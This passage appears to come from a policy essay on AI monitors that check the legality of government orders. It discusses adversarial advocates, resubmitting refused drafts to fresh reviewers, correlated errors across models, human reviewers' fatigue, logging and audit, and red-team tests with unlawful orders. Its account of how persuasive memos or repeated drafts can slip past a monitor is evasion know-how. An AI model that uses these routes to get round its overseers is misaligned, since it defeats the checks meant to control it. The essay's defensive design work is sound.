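4. The party is therefore a financial entity. Source: steps 1 to 3.

A reader could easily miss step 3 in a fluent paragraph, but the graph shows that no court decision supports it. The graph wouldn't reveal the higher court's ruling that the memo omits, so the monitor must still search for contrary authority. Researchers are still working out how to combine such graphs with language models.

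The main difficulty is getting access to records, since the ministry may hold the only copy or may have classified it. A monitor that can open every government database would also be a privacy risk. Where the monitor can't independently confirm a decisive fact, it should treat the fact as unproven and escalate. But it shouldn't treat every wrong citation as a sign of bad faith, since O'Keefe and colleagues note that briefs from even the largest law firms often contain errors.

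### An AI that argues against the order

A second advocate could read the plan and the supporting records and write the best case for refusal before the monitor rules. In the debate experiments, judges usually did better with two sides than with one, though some weaker judges gained nothing or did worse. Most of the benefit in the programming tests came from the critic's opening statement, so a single written reply might be enough, and it would take less computation than a full debate.

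The advocate would be most useful for finding what the memo leaves out. It would also give the opposition party a hearing of sorts. But an AI advocate lacks facts that only the party knows, such as that most of the 40 million was spent on deposits for campaign halls. Where secrecy isn't essential, the government should notify the party and let it respond.

An advocate that always argues for refusal might lead the monitor to block more lawful orders, since a skilled advocate can find an objection to almost any order. The critic in the programming tests was free to agree with the proposed solution, and a legal advocate should also be free to concede. A weak advocate may lead the monitor to approve more unlawful orders, because the monitor may take a poor objection as a sign that no better one exists. The government could reduce that risk by having a body outside the ministry choose and test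 the advocate.

### Fresh reviews and different models

When the serving AI revises a refused plan, a new copy of the monitor could review the revised plan without seeing the earlier ruling. Going by the legal trials, this would help the Claude models but not GPT-5.1.

Repeated submissions are more dangerous when each draft goes to a fresh reviewer, because that reviewer has no record of the earlier ones. The system around the monitor therefore has to count them. Claude Code, for example, stops and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If each draft of an unlawful order had an independent 5 percent chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval would be about 14 percent with a limit of three drafts and 40 percent with a limit of ten.

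The government could also require approval from several monitors built on different models. This works well if the monitors make different mistakes, but the legal experiments suggest that models from different developers make many of the same ones. Agreement among three monitors is therefore weaker evidence that an order is lawful than it would be if their mistakes were independent. Requiring agreement also increases false refusals. If three monitors each wrongly refuse 5 percent of lawful orders, independently of one another, together they will block about 14 percent of lawful orders.

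Disagreement among AI judges may be more useful than their agreement. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) proposes a panel of AI judges that check a system's answers against European rules and refer a case to a human when their scores differ too much. In a test on 49 cases, four small models matched the reference judgments between 51.5 and 69.1 percent of the time. None was best on all five legal criteria, which is some reason to use a mixture of models. But the study left for later work a test of its main idea, that disagreement identifies cases needing a human. Changing the order of the questions also reduced agreement with the reference judgments by as much as 25 percentage points, so some disagreements would have nothing to do with the law.

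A better-supported reason to keep the monitor and the serving AI on different models is that a monitor might favor a memo written in its own style. Dussert cites research in which AI evaluators favored job applications written by a model from their own family, regardless of quality.

### Sending cases to people

Proposals for AI oversight often leave the final decision to a human, but human reviewers did poorly in an experiment reported by Anthropic. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks in which an agent regularly asked permission to run commands. One request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it only 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after they had seen 50 or more requests.

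Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. A government lawyer reading a legal file would presumably do better than a programmer clicking through prompts. But the decline over time is a reason not to send people too many cases. A monitor that escalated just 5 percent of 1,000 orders would send someone 50 cases. The same page reports that users approve 97 percent of individual requests but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the figures are consistent with people examining a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones.

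Fixed categories are a safer way to choose those cases than the monitor's own doubt, which a persuasive memo can remove. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier may never approve certain listed actions, such as sending confidential data outside the organization, and users who want them must act outside that mode. A government could likewise require a human decision for any action against a political party, a court or a journalist, however confident the monitor is. Michael Chertoff's refusal in 2002 was based on a settled practice of the same kind, which left less room for argument.

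People can also be persuaded or pressured, as the interrogation memos showed. So the decision should go to a judge or another official whom the minister can't dismiss, and who should see the case against the order as well as the memo. Delay is harder to avoid, but if a bank is failing tonight, the law might allow a freeze of a few hours while a judge reads the file.

### Logging, publication and outside audit

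Forethought proposes that the US government keep comprehensive logs of its AI use and treat them as federal records, which agencies must preserve. For a legality monitor, the log should include every draft, every ruling and the sources the monitor consulted. Investigators of the 2002 memos did not have most of John Yoo's email, and a log like this would have left them much less to guess at.

Someone outside the ministry has to read the record. AI companies often can't, because their government contracts forbid them to keep data. Forethought suggests giving the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, more capacity to examine AI in national security, and letting whistleblowers in that field speak to Congress. Publishing rulings after a delay would let courts and outside lawyers find a bad interpretation before the government had relied on it for years,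 as the CIA relied on the memo on Abu Zubaydah.

The need for secrecy is the strongest objection to publication, and in some cases it justifies a long delay or heavy redaction. It is a weaker reason to withhold the legal interpretation itself, which an agency can often separate from the operational facts. All these measures are limited because they come after the event. An audit can't restore a prisoner's eyesight or rerun an election, though officials who expect an audit may be less willing to give the order.

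### Tests with orders known to be unlawful

The government can find out how often its monitor fails only by deliberately giving it unlawful orders. Testers would attach well-written memos to these orders, mix them into the monitor's normal work, and make sure no connected system could carry them out. They would also submit each order without its memo and include matching lawful orders.

Such tests need to be large. If a monitor refuses all 20 unlawful orders in a test, its true rate of false approval could still be as high as 14 percent, because a monitor with that rate would still refuse all 20 about one time in twenty (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). With 300 orders and no false approvals, the limit is about 1 percent. Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

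An outside body should write the test orders and keep them secret, as Apollo did with its second set. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that test questions can leak into later models' training data and that results may not last. Testers should therefore repeat the tests whenever the law, the monitor or the serving AI changes.

Finding suitable orders is the hardest part. If testers use only obviously illegal orders, they will miss the cases where a good memo matters most. Court decisions that struck down a government action despite a serious legal defense are a better source, because they provide both a credible argument for the action and an authoritative ruling against it. Famous cases may be in the model's training data, so testers should prefer newer decisions, or change the facts and have lawyers confirm that the answer stays the same.
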